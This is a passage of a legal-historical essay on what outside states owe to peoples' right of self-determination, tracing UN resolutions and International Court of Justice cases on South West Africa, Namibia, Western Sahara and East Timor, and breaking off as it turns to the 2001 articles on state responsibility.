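# What outside powers owe to peoples' self-determination, and what a superintelligence would owe

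## Self-determination and the outsider's legal interest, 1945 to 1975

Self-determination is the right of a people, rather than a government, to decide its own political status and pursue its own development. Lawyers disagree about it least when a colonial power governs a people from abroad or a foreign state occupies a people's land. In both cases, the ruling or occupying state plainly owes the people something, because it holds power that they should be exercising. An outside power, or "third state" in legal terms, is a state or other powerful actor that is neither the people concerned nor the state ruling or occupying them. It might trade with that state, sign treaties with it, arm it, vote on its conduct at the United Nations, or do nothing. How far international law governs those choices was an open question in 1945, and judges had answered part of it by 1975.

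Most of the answers came from the International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations. In 1966 it dismissed a case that two African states had brought against South Africa over its rule in South West Africa, now Namibia. In 1970 it wrote that every state has a legal interest in certain obligations. In 1971 it set out which dealings with South Africa over Namibia other states had to give up. In 1975 it found that two neighbours' historical ties to Western Sahara did not override the wishes of the territory's people.

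### The right and its holders

The United Nations Charter of 1945 mentions self-determination only briefly. Under Article 1(2), one of the organisation's purposes is to build good relations between countries on the footing of "equal rights and self-determination of peoples". The Charter calls self-determination a principle, not yet a right, and does not define "peoples". Governments soon disagreed about how widely the principle applied. The United Nations' *Article 1 (2)*, an official digest of practice under that clause, places the General Assembly's 1959 and 1960 decisions on Algeria, which France governed as part of its own territory, under the question of scope.

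Chapter XI of the Charter deals with colonies, which it calls non-self-governing territories. The United Nations keeps a list of them. The state responsible for such a territory, called the administering power, accepts as a "sacred trust" the duty to promote the well-being of the inhabitants. Under Article 73(e), it must send the United Nations information about conditions there. The chapter sets no date for independence.

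By 1960 many former colonies had joined the United Nations, and on 14 December they got the General Assembly to adopt the *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (resolution 1514). According to the UN yearbook chapter *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev first proposed the subject for the agenda, 43 African and Asian countries sponsored the text, and 89 states voted for it with none against. Nine abstained, including Britain, France and Portugal. Paragraph 2 contains the definition still in use: every people has a right to self-determination, which entitles it to choose its political status freely and to direct its own economic, social and cultural development. Paragraph 1 condemns "alien subjugation, domination and exploitation", wording broad enough to cover military occupation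 as well as overseas colonies.

After the First World War, the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, put former German and Ottoman territories under the tutelage of "advanced nations" because it held that their peoples could not yet stand by themselves. These arrangements were called mandates. Paragraph 3 of UN General Assembly resolution 1514 rejected that reasoning, declaring that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. The resolution also called for immediate steps to transfer all powers to the peoples of dependent territories, "without any conditions or reservations".

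Independence is only one of the things a people may choose. The day after adopting resolution 1514, the Assembly approved a more technical text, resolution 1541, the UN General Assembly's *Principles which should guide Members* (1960). It was responding to a dispute over reporting. Portugal and Spain described their possessions as "overseas provinces" rather than colonies, and Portugal sent no information about its own. Under resolution 1541, the duty to report is presumed to apply to a territory that is geographically separate from the country administering it and ethnically or culturally distinct from it. Evidence that the relationship arbitrarily subordinates the territory strengthens the presumption. In a companion resolution, 1542, the Assembly applied this test to Portugal and listed Angola, Mozambique, Goa, Macau and Timor, among others.

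Resolution 1541 also settled when the duty ends. A territory reaches a full measure of self-government in one of three ways:

- Independence: it emerges as a sovereign state.
- Free association: its people choose, by an informed and democratic process, to link themselves to an independent state. They write their own internal constitution and keep the freedom to change the arrangement later. The Cook Islands have stood in this relation to New Zealand since 1965.
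- Integration: it merges with an independent state on a footing of complete equality, with the same citizenship, rights and representation for both peoples.

The UN General Assembly set stricter conditions for integration than for independence or free association. The people must vote by universal adult suffrage, with full knowledge of the change, and the territory should already have "an advanced stage of self-government with free political institutions". This last condition is hard to reconcile with the Assembly's refusal, one day earlier, to let unpreparedness count against independence. The likely explanation is that a people in free association can reconsider, while resolution 1541 gives an integrated people no equivalent right. A people may take power over its own affairs whether or not anyone thinks it ready, but it has to show that it can choose responsibly before it gives up that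 power for good.

Outside the colonial setting, the holders of the right are harder to identify. Paragraph 6 of resolution 1514 condemns any attempt to disrupt a country's national unity and territorial integrity, and governments facing separatist movements rely on it. The same paragraph also protects colonies. Britain detached the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius before Mauritius became independent. In *Legal Consequences of the Separation of the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius* (2019), the International Court of Justice held that the right belongs to the people of a non-self-governing territory as a whole, so an administering power may not detach part of the territory without their free consent.

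### What the texts asked of outsiders

Most of this law concerns the administering power, but a few clauses also apply to other states. In Article 56 of the Charter, all members pledge to act jointly and separately, in cooperation with the organisation, towards aims that Article 55 connects with respect for self-determination. In paragraph 7 of resolution 1514, the Assembly told all states to observe the Charter and the Declaration on the basis of equality, non-interference in the internal affairs of states, and respect for the sovereign rights of all peoples. An outside state could comply with most of paragraph 7 by not interfering.

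The two human rights Covenants of 1966, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights, required more. Both open with the same article, common Article 1, whose third paragraph obliges the parties to respect the right of self-determination and promote its realisation, in conformity with the Charter. The paragraph lists states that administer colonies as only some of the parties it covers, so it also binds parties that administer none. The Covenants are treaties, so they are binding, but only on states that ratify them. Both came into force in 1976.

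Four years after the Covenants, the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation* (1970), or resolution 2625, stated that every state has a duty to promote self-determination, through joint and separate action, in accordance with the Charter. It added that a people resisting the forcible denial of its right may seek and receive support, within the purposes and principles of the Charter. It also added a fourth outcome to the three in resolution 1541, any other political status that a people freely determines. The declaration forbade states to intervene in one another's affairs, but it did not specify how much support a state can give before that support becomes intervention.

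The duty to "promote" self-determination is vague. A government could meet it with a speech, a vote or a shipment of rifles, and the texts don't specify which of these is enough or which goes too far. The legal force of the two declarations was also uncertain, because the Assembly can normally only make recommendations. The International Court of Justice eventually removed part of this doubt in its Chagos opinion, which treated resolution 1514 as declaring a right that already bound states as custom, meaning a rule that arises from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. That finding covers the people's right, but how much an outsider must do to support that right is a separate question.

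### Ethiopia and Liberia against South Africa

The Court can consider a right that an outsider wants to defend in two kinds of proceeding. In a contentious case, one state sues another. Both must have consented to the Court's jurisdiction, and the judgment binds them. In an advisory proceeding, the Court answers a legal question from a United Nations body such as the General Assembly or the Security Council. Its opinion does not bind as a judgment does, but the proceeding needs no defendant's consent. A people without a state cannot start either proceeding in its own name, so someone else has to bring the matter.

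In November 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, as former members of the League of Nations, sued South Africa in the International Court of Justice over its rule of South West Africa. South Africa had held the former German colony under a League mandate since 1920. After the League dissolved, South Africa refused to place the territory under United Nations trusteeship and extended apartheid there. *Summary of the Judgment of 18 July 1966* (International Court of Justice, 1966) lists among the complaints South Africa's failure to promote the inhabitants' well-being to the utmost, its failure to report, and its attempts to alter the mandate without United Nations consent. The Court found in 1962 that it had jurisdiction, and nearly four more years of pleading followed.

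The International Court of Justice (1966) then dismissed Ethiopia and Liberia's claims against South Africa without ruling on their merits. The judges divided seven to seven, and the President, Sir Percy Spender, broke the tie with his casting vote. The majority distinguished two kinds of clause in the mandate. Some gave League members rights of their own, for instance for their nationals in the territory. Others governed how South Africa treated the inhabitants, and the majority held that South Africa answered for those only to the League as an institution, through its Council. In the majority's view, Ethiopia and Liberia could have raised the matter in the League's organs while the League existed, but they had never held a separate right to call South Africa to account, and the League's end did not give them one.

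The applicants had argued that a "sacred trust of civilization" must concern every civilised nation. The International Court of Justice accepted that all states have an interest in humanitarian matters, but held that this does not in itself make the interest a legal one, a distinction on which much of the later law depends. In the Court's view, a moral ideal creates rights and obligations only when a legal instrument gives it that form, and only to the extent that the instrument provides. The Court also rejected the argument that the trust would be worthless unless someone could sue to enforce it. If a correct reading of the law left nobody entitled to claim performance, "the consequences of this must be accepted". Ruling otherwise would have allowed an *actio popularis*, the right of any member of a community to sue in the public interest, which international law did not then recognise.

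The majority had a practical concern. If 40 or 50 League governments could each confront a mandatory with its own view of how to run the territory, the Council's authority would be weakened. The majority also avoided saying that a legal interest must be material. The applicants lost because no text or rule had "clearly vested" the interest in them, and a different text or rule might do so. Still, the outcome meant that a people without a state had no one to press its legal claims except institutions that its ruler could defy. Several dissenting judges thought the law already recognised general interests of the kind the applicants claimed.

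Newly independent governments resented the judgment. According to a record kept by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO), a Pakistani delegate told a meeting of Asian and African governments' legal advisers that the Court's dismissal of such a claim on a technical ground was shocking to the world's conscience. He admitted that he had not yet read the whole judgment.

### A legal interest for every state

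The Court changed its language less than four years later, in an unrelated case. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company that a Spanish court had declared bankrupt. In paragraph 33 of the judgment, the Court separated the obligations that one state owes another, such as those on the treatment of foreign investors, from the obligations that a state owes to the international community as a whole. The judges wrote that obligations of the second kind are by their nature the concern of all states, and that the rights involved are so important that every state can claim a legal interest in protecting them. Lawyers call these obligations *erga omnes*, Latin for "towards all". The Court's examples were the bans on aggression and genocide and the basic rights of the human person, including protection from slavery and racial discrimination.

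This passage comes close to reversing the 1966 judgment. It treats the general interest that the majority had kept outside the law as a legal interest for some rights. But the passage did not decide the case. Belgium was claiming for shareholders' losses, and it lost because only Canada, the company's own state, could bring that claim. The passage's examples also did not include self-determination. Later in the judgment, the Court observed that human rights instruments of worldwide scope do not entitle states to protect victims regardless of their nationality, which is hard to reconcile with a broad reading of paragraph 33. In 1970 a careful lawyer could say that outsiders had a legal interest in some fundamental rights, but would have hesitated to say which rights or what that interest allowed a state to do in court.

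Having a legal interest in a right is different from owing a duty to act for it. A state with a legal interest may protest a violation, demand that it stop and, if a court has jurisdiction over both states, sue. But it breaks no rule by doing nothing, whereas a state with a duty breaks the law if it fails to carry it out. Suppose a town lets any resident sue a factory for polluting the river. Every resident then has a legal interest in clean water, but none has to sue. If the town also forbids residents to buy from the factory while the pollution lasts, they have a duty, and anyone who keeps buying breaks it. *Barcelona Traction* gave states a legal interest, but it does not follow from every state's right to complain that any state must help.

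### Namibia, 1971

Within months of the 1966 judgment, the General Assembly declared South Africa's mandate over Namibia at an end, on the ground that South Africa had disavowed it. The Assembly could not make South Africa leave, so it turned to the Security Council, whose decisions bind every member of the United Nations. In 1969 the Council called on South Africa to withdraw, and then set a deadline of 4 October. South Africa was still there in 1970, when the Council adopted resolution 276. The resolution declared South Africa's presence illegal and all its acts on behalf of Namibia since the end of the mandate invalid. It also called on every state to refrain from dealings inconsistent with that finding. The Council then asked the Court what legal consequences followed for states.

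*Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), usually called the Namibia opinion, avoided the obstacle of 1966. A United Nations organ had asked the International Court of Justice for the opinion, so no applicant had to prove a legal interest. The Court also read the mandate differently. In 1966 the majority had insisted on the meaning the League's founders gave it. In 1971 the Court held that the "sacred trust" was an evolving concept, and that fifty years of legal development, including resolution 1514, left little doubt that its ultimate objective was the self-determination and independence of the peoples concerned.

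The International Court of Justice then turned to the obligations of individual states, starting with Article 25 of the Charter, under which members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. South Africa's defenders argued that the article covered only enforcement measures such as sanctions, and that the Council had in any case only urged states to act. The Court rejected both arguments. It said that whether a resolution binds depends on its terms, the discussions behind it, the Charter provisions the Council invoked and the surrounding circumstances. By that test, the Council had made binding decisions, which applied to states outside the Council and to Council members that had voted against them. The Court added that a binding finding of illegality "cannot remain without consequence".

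For South Africa the consequence was withdrawal. For other members of the United Nations there were two. The first is non-recognition, the duty not to treat the unlawful situation as lawful, and the second is non-assistance, the duty not to give aid that helps to maintain it. The International Court of Justice spelled out in unusual detail what states had to stop doing:

- They could make no treaty with South Africa where it claimed to act for Namibia, and could not apply existing two-party treaties of that kind that involved active cooperation between governments.
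- They could send no diplomatic mission to South Africa whose remit included Namibia and no consular agents to the territory, and had to withdraw any already there. They also had to make clear to South Africa that ordinary diplomatic relations implied no recognition of its authority over Namibia.
- They had to avoid economic and other dealings with South Africa, on behalf of or concerning Namibia, that might entrench its authority there.

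Nearly everything on the list requires states to abstain from something. The opinion did not require them to cut ties with South Africa itself, or to send Namibians arms or money. It put the obligation to bring the situation to an end "especially upon Members of the United Nations", but left the UN's political organs to decide what further measures to take, how far they should go and who should apply them. Lawyers now call such practical steps the modalities of ending a violation, and the Court has continued to leave them to those organs.

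The International Court of Justice applied one exception to the whole list, holding that non-recognition should not deprive Namibians of the advantages of international cooperation. Complete non-recognition would have hurt the people it was meant to serve. If no foreign authority accepted any document from the South African administration, a Namibian might have been unable to prove a marriage or a date of birth abroad. The Court therefore held that South Africa's official acts were invalid, but that the invalidity did not extend to acts such as the registration of births, deaths and marriages, whose effects others could ignore "only to the detriment of the inhabitants". It also held that some multilateral treaties, including humanitarian conventions, had to stay in operation because the people would suffer if they lapsed.

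The exception is easy to apply to a birth certificate but harder to apply to a mine that pays wages to local workers and taxes to the unlawful administration. Refusing to deal with the mine hurts the inhabitants, while dealing with it helps keep the administration in power. The opinion has a rule against each of these harms but none for cases where avoiding one causes the other.

South Africa also offered defences that any paternal ruler might raise. It wanted to submit evidence that its policy of separate development aimed in good faith at the inhabitants' welfare. The Court declined to hear this evidence because the laws were a matter of public record and imposed distinctions based exclusively on race, so it did not need to investigate the government's intentions or the effects on welfare. South Africa then proposed a plebiscite, supervised jointly by its government and the Court, in which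 the inhabitants would choose between continued South African administration and United Nations administration. Independence would not have been an option. The Court rejected this proposal too, having already found South Africa's presence illegal.

The judges agreed less about other states' duties than about South Africa's. They voted thirteen to two that South Africa must withdraw from Namibia, and eleven to four on what other states owed. According to the International Court of Justice's own summary, Judges Petrén and Onyeama joined the majority on withdrawal but thought the opinion gave non-recognition too broad a scope. Judges Fitzmaurice and Gros disputed the ending of the mandate itself. South Africa did not withdraw after the opinion, and Namibia became independent only in 1990.

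The opinion was also unclear about where the outsiders' duties came from. For members of the United Nations, the International Court of Justice relied on the Council's binding decision. On that reading, an outsider owes nothing until the Council acts, and any of its five permanent members can prevent it from acting. Yet the judges also invoked "general international law", and they addressed states that did not belong to the United Nations and so had no duty to obey the Council. They wrote that for those states too, the declaration of illegality barred any claim that the situation was lawful, and that it was for those states to act accordingly. They used the phrase *erga omnes* here to mean that the illegality held good against all states, whereas in *Barcelona Traction* it had referred to obligations owed to all. The Court also reminded every state that the injured party was a people, which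 had to look to the international community for help. Whether outsiders would have owed Namibians anything without resolution 276 remained unsettled until lawyers connected such duties with peremptory norms, which are rules from which no agreement or practice may depart.

### Western Sahara, 1975

The Namibia opinion set out what outsiders should withhold from an unlawful ruler. The Western Sahara case concerned outsiders who wanted the territory for themselves. Spain had colonised Western Sahara in the 1880s. As Spain prepared to hold a referendum there, Morocco and Mauritania each argued that the land had belonged to them before the Spanish came. In December 1974 the General Assembly put the historical question to the Court and urged Spain to postpone the vote.

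The Court accepted part of each claimant's case. It found that the territory had not been ownerless land when Spain arrived, that some of its tribes had owed allegiance to the Sultan of Morocco, and that its nomads shared certain rights, including some relating to land, with the peoples of what became Mauritania. But none of this amounted to sovereignty over the territory, and the Court found no tie that might affect the application of resolution 1514 or of self-determination through the free and genuine expression of the will of the territory's peoples. Morocco and Mauritania could cite their history to persuade the inhabitants to join them, but not as a substitute for the inhabitants' decision. Judge Hardy Dillard wrote separately that the people should determine the destiny of the territory, and not the other way round.

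In its Western Sahara opinion of 16 October 1975, the International Court of Justice described self-determination as the need to pay regard to the freely expressed will of peoples. The General Assembly kept some discretion over forms and procedures. It had sometimes not consulted a population, either because it did not consider that population a people or because special circumstances made consultation unnecessary. The Court took the same approach in its later Chagos opinion, which found that custom does not prescribe one mechanism for every case, but that the choice must be free and genuine. Spain had not yet held its referendum when the Court delivered the Western Sahara opinion.

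## East Timor and the limits of the Court's jurisdiction

On 7 December 1975, less than eight weeks after the International Court of Justice delivered its Western Sahara opinion, Indonesian troops invaded East Timor, a Portuguese colony some 430 kilometres from the north coast of Australia. Australia objected to the invasion but later recognised Indonesia's rule, and then agreed with Indonesia to share the oil and gas under the sea between East Timor and Australia. Portugal sued Australia over that agreement, asking the Court to rule that Australia had broken the law. *East Timor (Portugal v. Australia)* (1995) therefore concerns an outside power that did business with the state occupying a people's land. Fourteen of the sixteen judges held that they could not decide whether Australia had acted unlawfully.

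### The invasion and the seabed

Portugal's dictatorship had treated its colonies as provinces with no right to leave. A revolution in April 1974 ended that policy, and political parties soon formed in East Timor. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Skubiszewski* (1995) describes three of them. Fretilin wanted independence, Apodeti wanted to join Indonesia, and the UDT first favoured gradual autonomy and later union with Indonesia. Fighting broke out, and in August 1975 the Portuguese authorities withdrew to a small offshore island. Fretilin declared independence on 28 November. Indonesia invaded on 7 December, and the Portuguese left altogether the next day. In July 1976 Indonesia annexed the territory by law, claiming that the East Timorese had asked for this.

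The United Nations did not accept the annexation. In resolution 384 of December 1975, the Security Council called on Indonesia to withdraw its forces without delay and on all states to respect East Timor's territorial integrity and its people's right to self-determination. It repeated both calls in April 1976. The General Assembly rejected the claim that East Timor had become part of Indonesia, because its people had not been able to exercise their right freely. The pressure then faded, with the Council passing no resolution on East Timor after 1976 and the Assembly none after 1982. The territory stayed on the list of non-self-governing territories, though, and the Secretary-General kept seeking a settlement.

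Australia's position changed faster. In April 1976 its representative told the Security Council that the East Timorese should choose freely and with full knowledge of the alternatives (quoted in Weeramantry 1995, *Dissenting opinion of Judge Weeramantry*). In January 1978 Australia recognised the annexation *de facto*, accepting Indonesia's control as a fact. The foreign minister said it would be unrealistic to keep refusing. That December he announced that opening talks on the seabed would signify recognition *de jure*, or acceptance of the annexation as legally valid, and the talks opened in February 1979. He still criticised how Indonesia had taken the territory. Few governments went even as far as *de facto* recognition. Skubiszewski counted fourteen besides Australia, including India, Sweden and the United States, and doubted some of those.

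The seabed gave Australia a reason to settle the matter. In 1971 and 1972 it had agreed a seabed boundary with Indonesia that left a break opposite East Timor, which became known as the Timor Gap. When the new talks failed to produce a boundary there, the two governments signed a treaty on 11 December 1989 creating a "Zone of Cooperation" of about 67,800 square kilometres. They would jointly control the largest part and split its proceeds equally. Each would run a smaller area nearer its own side and pass some of the tax revenue to the other. The treaty was to last at least 40 years unless they agreed on a permanent boundary first or decided otherwise. Portugal cited estimates of between 500 million and 5 billion barrels of petroleum. The text referred to East Timor as an "Indonesian Province", and Weeramantry pointed out that it set aside no money for the East Timorese, who would want the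 oil if they ever governed themselves.

### Suing one state over another's occupation

Portugal had a practical reason for suing Australia rather than Indonesia. Portugal and Australia had both filed declarations consenting in advance to the Court's jurisdiction over disputes with any other state that had done the same, but Indonesia had not.

Portugal therefore confined its case to what Australia had done. Australia had negotiated, signed and begun to carry out the 1989 treaty, passed a law to apply it, and refused to negotiate with Portugal about the same seabed. Portugal argued that these acts broke Australia's own duty to treat East Timor as a non-self-governing territory with Portugal as its administering power. On this view, the judges could assess Australia's conduct without judging Indonesia's. Portugal conceded that if they had to rule on Indonesia's invasion or the treaty's validity,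 they could not hear the case.

Australia replied that Portugal was suing it in Indonesia's place. One of its lawyers told the judges that Australia did not intend to serve as a "scapegoat", and that any responsibility it had could only derive from Indonesia's. Australia also argued that it had no real dispute with Portugal, since it accepted that the East Timorese had a right to self-determination. The judges rejected that argument. Portugal had accused Australia of breaking the law and Australia had denied it, which was enough to establish a dispute between them, even if Portugal's main opponent was Indonesia.

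The argument about Indonesia succeeded because of a 1954 case over Albanian gold that German forces had taken from Rome in 1943. Italy claimed the gold as compensation, saying that Albania had wrongfully expropriated Italian assets. Britain claimed it towards a debt that Albania owed under an earlier judgment. The Court could not award the gold to Italy without first finding that Albania had wronged Italy, and it refused to make that finding in Albania's absence. Under the Monetary Gold rule, which comes from this case, the Court will not decide a case whose very subject is the legal position of an absent state that has not consented.

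The rule does not bar every judgment that would be inconvenient for an absent state. In 1992 the Court let the Pacific island state of Nauru sue Australia over phosphate mining, although Australia had administered the island jointly with Britain and New Zealand. A finding against Australia would have reflected badly on its two partners, but the Court could decide the claim against Australia without first making any finding about them.

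In the East Timor case the majority thought that it did need to make such a finding. Portugal's complaint assumed that only Portugal could make a treaty for East Timor. Australia answered that even if Portugal had once held that power, it had since passed to Indonesia. To choose between these positions, the International Court of Justice would have had to decide whether Indonesia could acquire the power after invading and occupying East Timor, which meant deciding whether the invasion and occupation were lawful. The majority concluded that Indonesia's rights and obligations would be the very subject of such a judgment, and that the Court could not decide the case without Indonesia's consent.

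### Paragraph 29

Portugal's second argument was that the rights of the East Timorese were *erga omnes*, or valid against every state. It said that Australia therefore had to respect them whether or not another state was also violating them, and that Portugal could demand this of Australia alone. The Court's answer to this argument is the best-known passage of the judgment.

In paragraph 29, the International Court of Justice called Portugal's assertion that self-determination has an *erga omnes* character "irreproachable", and described self-determination as "one of the essential principles of contemporary international law". This added self-determination to the examples of *erga omnes* obligations the Court had given in *Barcelona Traction*. But the Court also held that the *erga omnes* character of a rule and the need for consent to jurisdiction "are two different things". However important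 the obligation, it could not rule on one state's conduct if doing so would imply an evaluation of the conduct of another state that was not a party to the case.

The two statements are compatible because how widely a duty applies is a separate question from whether a particular court has authority over the parties. In the earlier example of a town that forbids residents to buy from a polluting factory, suppose that the town's court can try only people who agree to appear, and that the factory's owner does not agree. A resident who buys from the factory may still be breaking the rule. But if the resident denies that the factory is polluting, the court has to judge the owner's conduct before it can judge the resident's. It can't do that without the owner's agreement, so it can neither convict nor acquit the resident.

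The Court declined to rule on whether Australia had broken a duty to the East Timorese, "whatever the importance of the questions raised", so its judgment neither cleared Australia nor found against it. The reason was different from the one in 1966, when Ethiopia and Liberia lost because the Court found they had no legal interest in their claims. Portugal lost in 1995 because Indonesia had not consented to the Court's jurisdiction. The Court did not decide whether Portugal was entitled to sue on behalf of the East Timorese.

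Paragraph 29 is worded more broadly than the 1954 rule. In the gold case the absent state's position had to be the very subject of the decision, whereas here the Court spoke of a judgment that would "imply an evaluation" of the absent state's conduct. Almost any finding that an outsider has helped an unlawful occupier implies an evaluation of the occupier. Read literally, the sentence would make it nearly impossible for one state to enforce the duty of non-assistance against another in this Court unless the occupier agreed to take part. Later in the judgment the Court returned to narrower language, asking whether a ruling on Indonesia was a "prerequisite" for a ruling on Australia. This describes the decision better but still excludes many such cases, because the outsider's duty usually depends on someone else's breach.

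### What the resolutions required of outsiders

Finally, Portugal argued that the Court would not have to judge Indonesia for itself. The General Assembly and the Security Council had already settled East Timor's status and named Portugal as its administering power, and the Court could take those decisions as "givens".

The International Court of Justice addressed Portugal's argument in paragraphs 31 and 32. It noted that both parties to the case, as well as the General Assembly and its committees, still treated East Timor as a non-self-governing territory. But Portugal's argument also required the UN resolutions to oblige other states to reject Indonesia's authority there and deal only with Portugal, and the Court was not persuaded that they "went so far". A reference to Portugal as the administering power did not by itself create such an obligation. The Court gave two further reasons. Several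 states had made treaties with Indonesia that could apply to East Timor, without any reservation about the territory. And neither the Assembly nor the Security Council responded when Portugal circulated its protest against the 1989 treaty at the United Nations.

The contrast with Namibia helps to explain the first of these conclusions. In Namibia's case, the Security Council had declared the occupation illegal and restricted other states' dealings with the occupier. On East Timor, it told Indonesia to leave and all states to respect the people's rights, but it did not specify what other governments had to stop doing. The Court did not decide whether the East Timor resolutions could be binding. Under its reasoning, the result could be different if the Council had already found an occupation illegal and told other states how to act.

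The other evidence is weaker. Skubiszewski looked at the treaties Australia had cited, which were agreements to avoid double taxation. They did not mention East Timor or deal with territory, so a government could sign one without accepting the annexation. The 1989 treaty, by contrast, named East Timor as an Indonesian province and disposed of its seabed. The silence at the United Nations may not mean agreement either, since a political body may fail to answer a protest for many other reasons.

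The majority also considered only whether the resolutions created a duty not to recognise Indonesia's authority. It left open the question that matters most for outsiders, which is whether general international law creates that duty without any resolution. Skubiszewski thought it does. In his view, the rule against recognising territory taken by force is "self-executory", meaning that it applies without an order from the Security Council. He acknowledged that Portugal had not asked the Court to rule on non-recognition, but thought the judges could hardly state the principles of the case and leave that one out.

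### The two dissents

Weeramantry built his dissent on facts that Australia admitted or could not deny. Australia accepted that East Timor was still a non-self-governing territory whose people had a right to self-determination. He argued that they therefore owned their natural resources. Australia had signed a treaty dividing resources that partly belonged to them, without consent from them or any authorised representative, and without asking the United Nations. Oil is not renewable, and the whole deposit might be gone in 40 years. Weeramantry thought these facts were enough to decide whether Australia had respected the people's rights, and that how Indonesia came to be in East Timor didn't matter because the complaint was about the treaty Australia had signed.

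Weeramantry also tested the majority's rule with an example. Suppose one state raids another and carries off a historic object, which a third state then acquires. The owner sues the third state, which has accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Under the majority's rule, the case would fail because the owner must prove the raid and the raider has not consented to jurisdiction. The third state would keep the object. Weeramantry thought that a rule with such results could not be a settled principle of law. He saw an *erga omnes* right as a set of separate rights, one against each state, and so held that the right against Australia did not depend on the right against Indonesia. Otherwise, Indonesia could shield every government that dealt with it over East Timor by withholding its consent.

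He also had a precedent in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, where Britain argued in the alternative that Yugoslavia had laid the mines that damaged British ships, with Albania's connivance. Yugoslavia was not a party, yet the Court examined the evidence and sent naval experts to a Yugoslav port. The precedent is less helpful to him than it looks, because the Court found that nobody knew who had laid the mines and so never had to decide whether it could hold Yugoslavia responsible in its absence.

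The majority has a better reply to Weeramantry's main argument. Australia had admitted that the East Timorese had a right to self-determination, but not that Indonesia lacked authority in the meantime. Its foreign minister told the Australian Senate in February 1995 that a people could have the right while another state held sovereignty over it, and that Australia had taken the same view of Portugal before 1975. If Indonesia had taken Portugal's place, it might have been able to make a treaty over the seabed, as an administering power sometimes can. To reject this argument, the Court would have had to find that Indonesia had not taken Portugal's place, or rely on someone else's finding. The dissenters relied on the General Assembly, which had rejected the annexation in 1976 and 1977. They disagreed with the majority largely over how much those resolutions had settled. The dissenters' reading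 seems more natural on the annexation itself, but less secure on whether Australia therefore had to deal with Portugal or with nobody.

Skubiszewski, whom Portugal had chosen as a judge for this case under the Court's rules, argued that the Court could have granted at least part of Portugal's first request without mentioning the treaty or Indonesia. This proposal was more modest, and it is harder to answer. The request was only for a declaration that the rights of the East Timorese, and Portugal's powers as administrator, were valid against Australia, which had to respect them. The majority refused because, in its view, all of Portugal's claims raised the question of who could make treaties for East Timor. The claims about the treaty did raise that question, but a declaration that Australia must respect a people's right to self-determination would not obviously have done so. The majority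 might have replied that the declaration would have settled nothing, because Australia already accepted that duty. Even so, the declaration would have put the principle in the binding part of the judgment rather than only in the reasoning, where the majority left it.

Skubiszewski also went further than the majority in stating what outsiders owed. They must do nothing to weaken the territory's status or its people's exercise of their right. A state that makes an agreement affecting the territory must take special care of the people's interests, as far as it can, and in East Timor's case must consult both the administering power and the people's legitimate representatives. Australia had argued that it had no practical choice, because only Indonesia could make an effective agreement about the seabed. Skubiszewski replied that accepting this argument without limits could undermine any legal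 rule. He added that governments had recently seen supposedly permanent "realities" collapse from Berlin to Vladivostok.

The need to consult the people raises a difficulty for Portugal as well. *Separate opinion of Judge Vereshchetin* agrees with the majority that Indonesia's absence barred the case, but it identifies the people of East Timor as a second absent party and treats the failure to consult them as another bar. Australia had not sought their consent before it signed the treaty, and Portugal had not sought it before it sued in their name. Both governments told the Court what was good for the East Timorese but offered little evidence of what the East Timorese wanted. Requiring consultation is a severe rule of procedure, because people under military occupation may be unable to authorise anyone. But it addresses the risk that an outsider acting for a people will put its own judgment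 in place of theirs.

### The vote, independence and the boundary

In August 1999, four years after the judgment, the East Timorese were able to vote on their status in a ballot organised by the United Nations. A large majority rejected autonomy within Indonesia. Militias and Indonesian soldiers responded with killing and destruction before an international force arrived. The United Nations then administered the territory until it became independent as Timor-Leste in May 2002. Avgustin (2020), in *The United Nations and Self-Determination in the Case of East Timor*, writes that independence followed decades of violence under Indonesian occupation.

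The judgment probably deserves little credit for this. The Court had ordered nothing, and the 1989 treaty stayed in force. The ballot became possible after President Suharto fell from power in Indonesia in 1998 and his successor agreed to it in talks with Portugal and the United Nations. At most, the judgment made it harder to argue that the people's right to self-determination had lapsed with time, because Australia, which had gone further than any other government in accepting the annexation, had affirmed that right in court. Skubiszewski expected this restatement of the right to help Portugal outside the courtroom. But East Timor had never left the United Nations list, and Portugal already had a place in the talks, so the restatement probably had little effect.

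The 1989 treaty ended with Indonesian rule. Australia and the United Nations administration provisionally kept its terms, with the United Nations acting for East Timor in Indonesia's place. At independence, Australia signed a new treaty with Timor-Leste that gave the new state a much larger share of the revenue. Neither arrangement fixed a permanent boundary. In March 2002, two months before East Timor became a state that could bring cases in its own name, Australia withdrew its consent to compulsory settlement of maritime boundary disputes, both by the Court and under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Bialek's *Opinion Regarding Australia's Declarations of 21 March 2002* examined the consequences for the new state, which appeared to have lost the power to take Australia to court over the boundary because the missing consent was now Australia's rather than Indonesia's, as it had been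 in 1995.

Under the Convention, a state that excludes judges from its boundary disputes may still have to accept conciliation, in which a panel hears both sides and proposes a settlement that neither has to adopt. Timor-Leste began conciliation with Australia in 2016, and in March 2018 the two governments signed a maritime boundary treaty that they had negotiated with the conciliators' help. The Court has never ruled on whether Australia wronged the East Timorese in 1989.

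## The Wall opinion and the source of outsiders' duties

In 1971 the Court told outsiders what to withhold from South Africa over Namibia, relying mainly on a Security Council decision. In 1995 it left open whether Australia had owed the East Timorese anything similar without such an instruction from the Council. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the General Assembly to codify international law, gave a general answer. It said that a grave enough breach by one state gives every other state duties of its own. In 2004 the Court held that all states had duties of this kind because Israel was building a wall in occupied Palestinian territory, although a veto had kept the Security Council from acting. The Court seemed to derive those duties from a different source than the Commission had, and judges and scholars still disagree about which source is right.

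### The 2001 articles on state responsibility

The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) is a code of 59 articles on what follows when a state breaks any international obligation. Most concern the state at fault, which has to stop the breach and repair the damage. Articles 16, 40, 41 and 48 matter most to outsiders.

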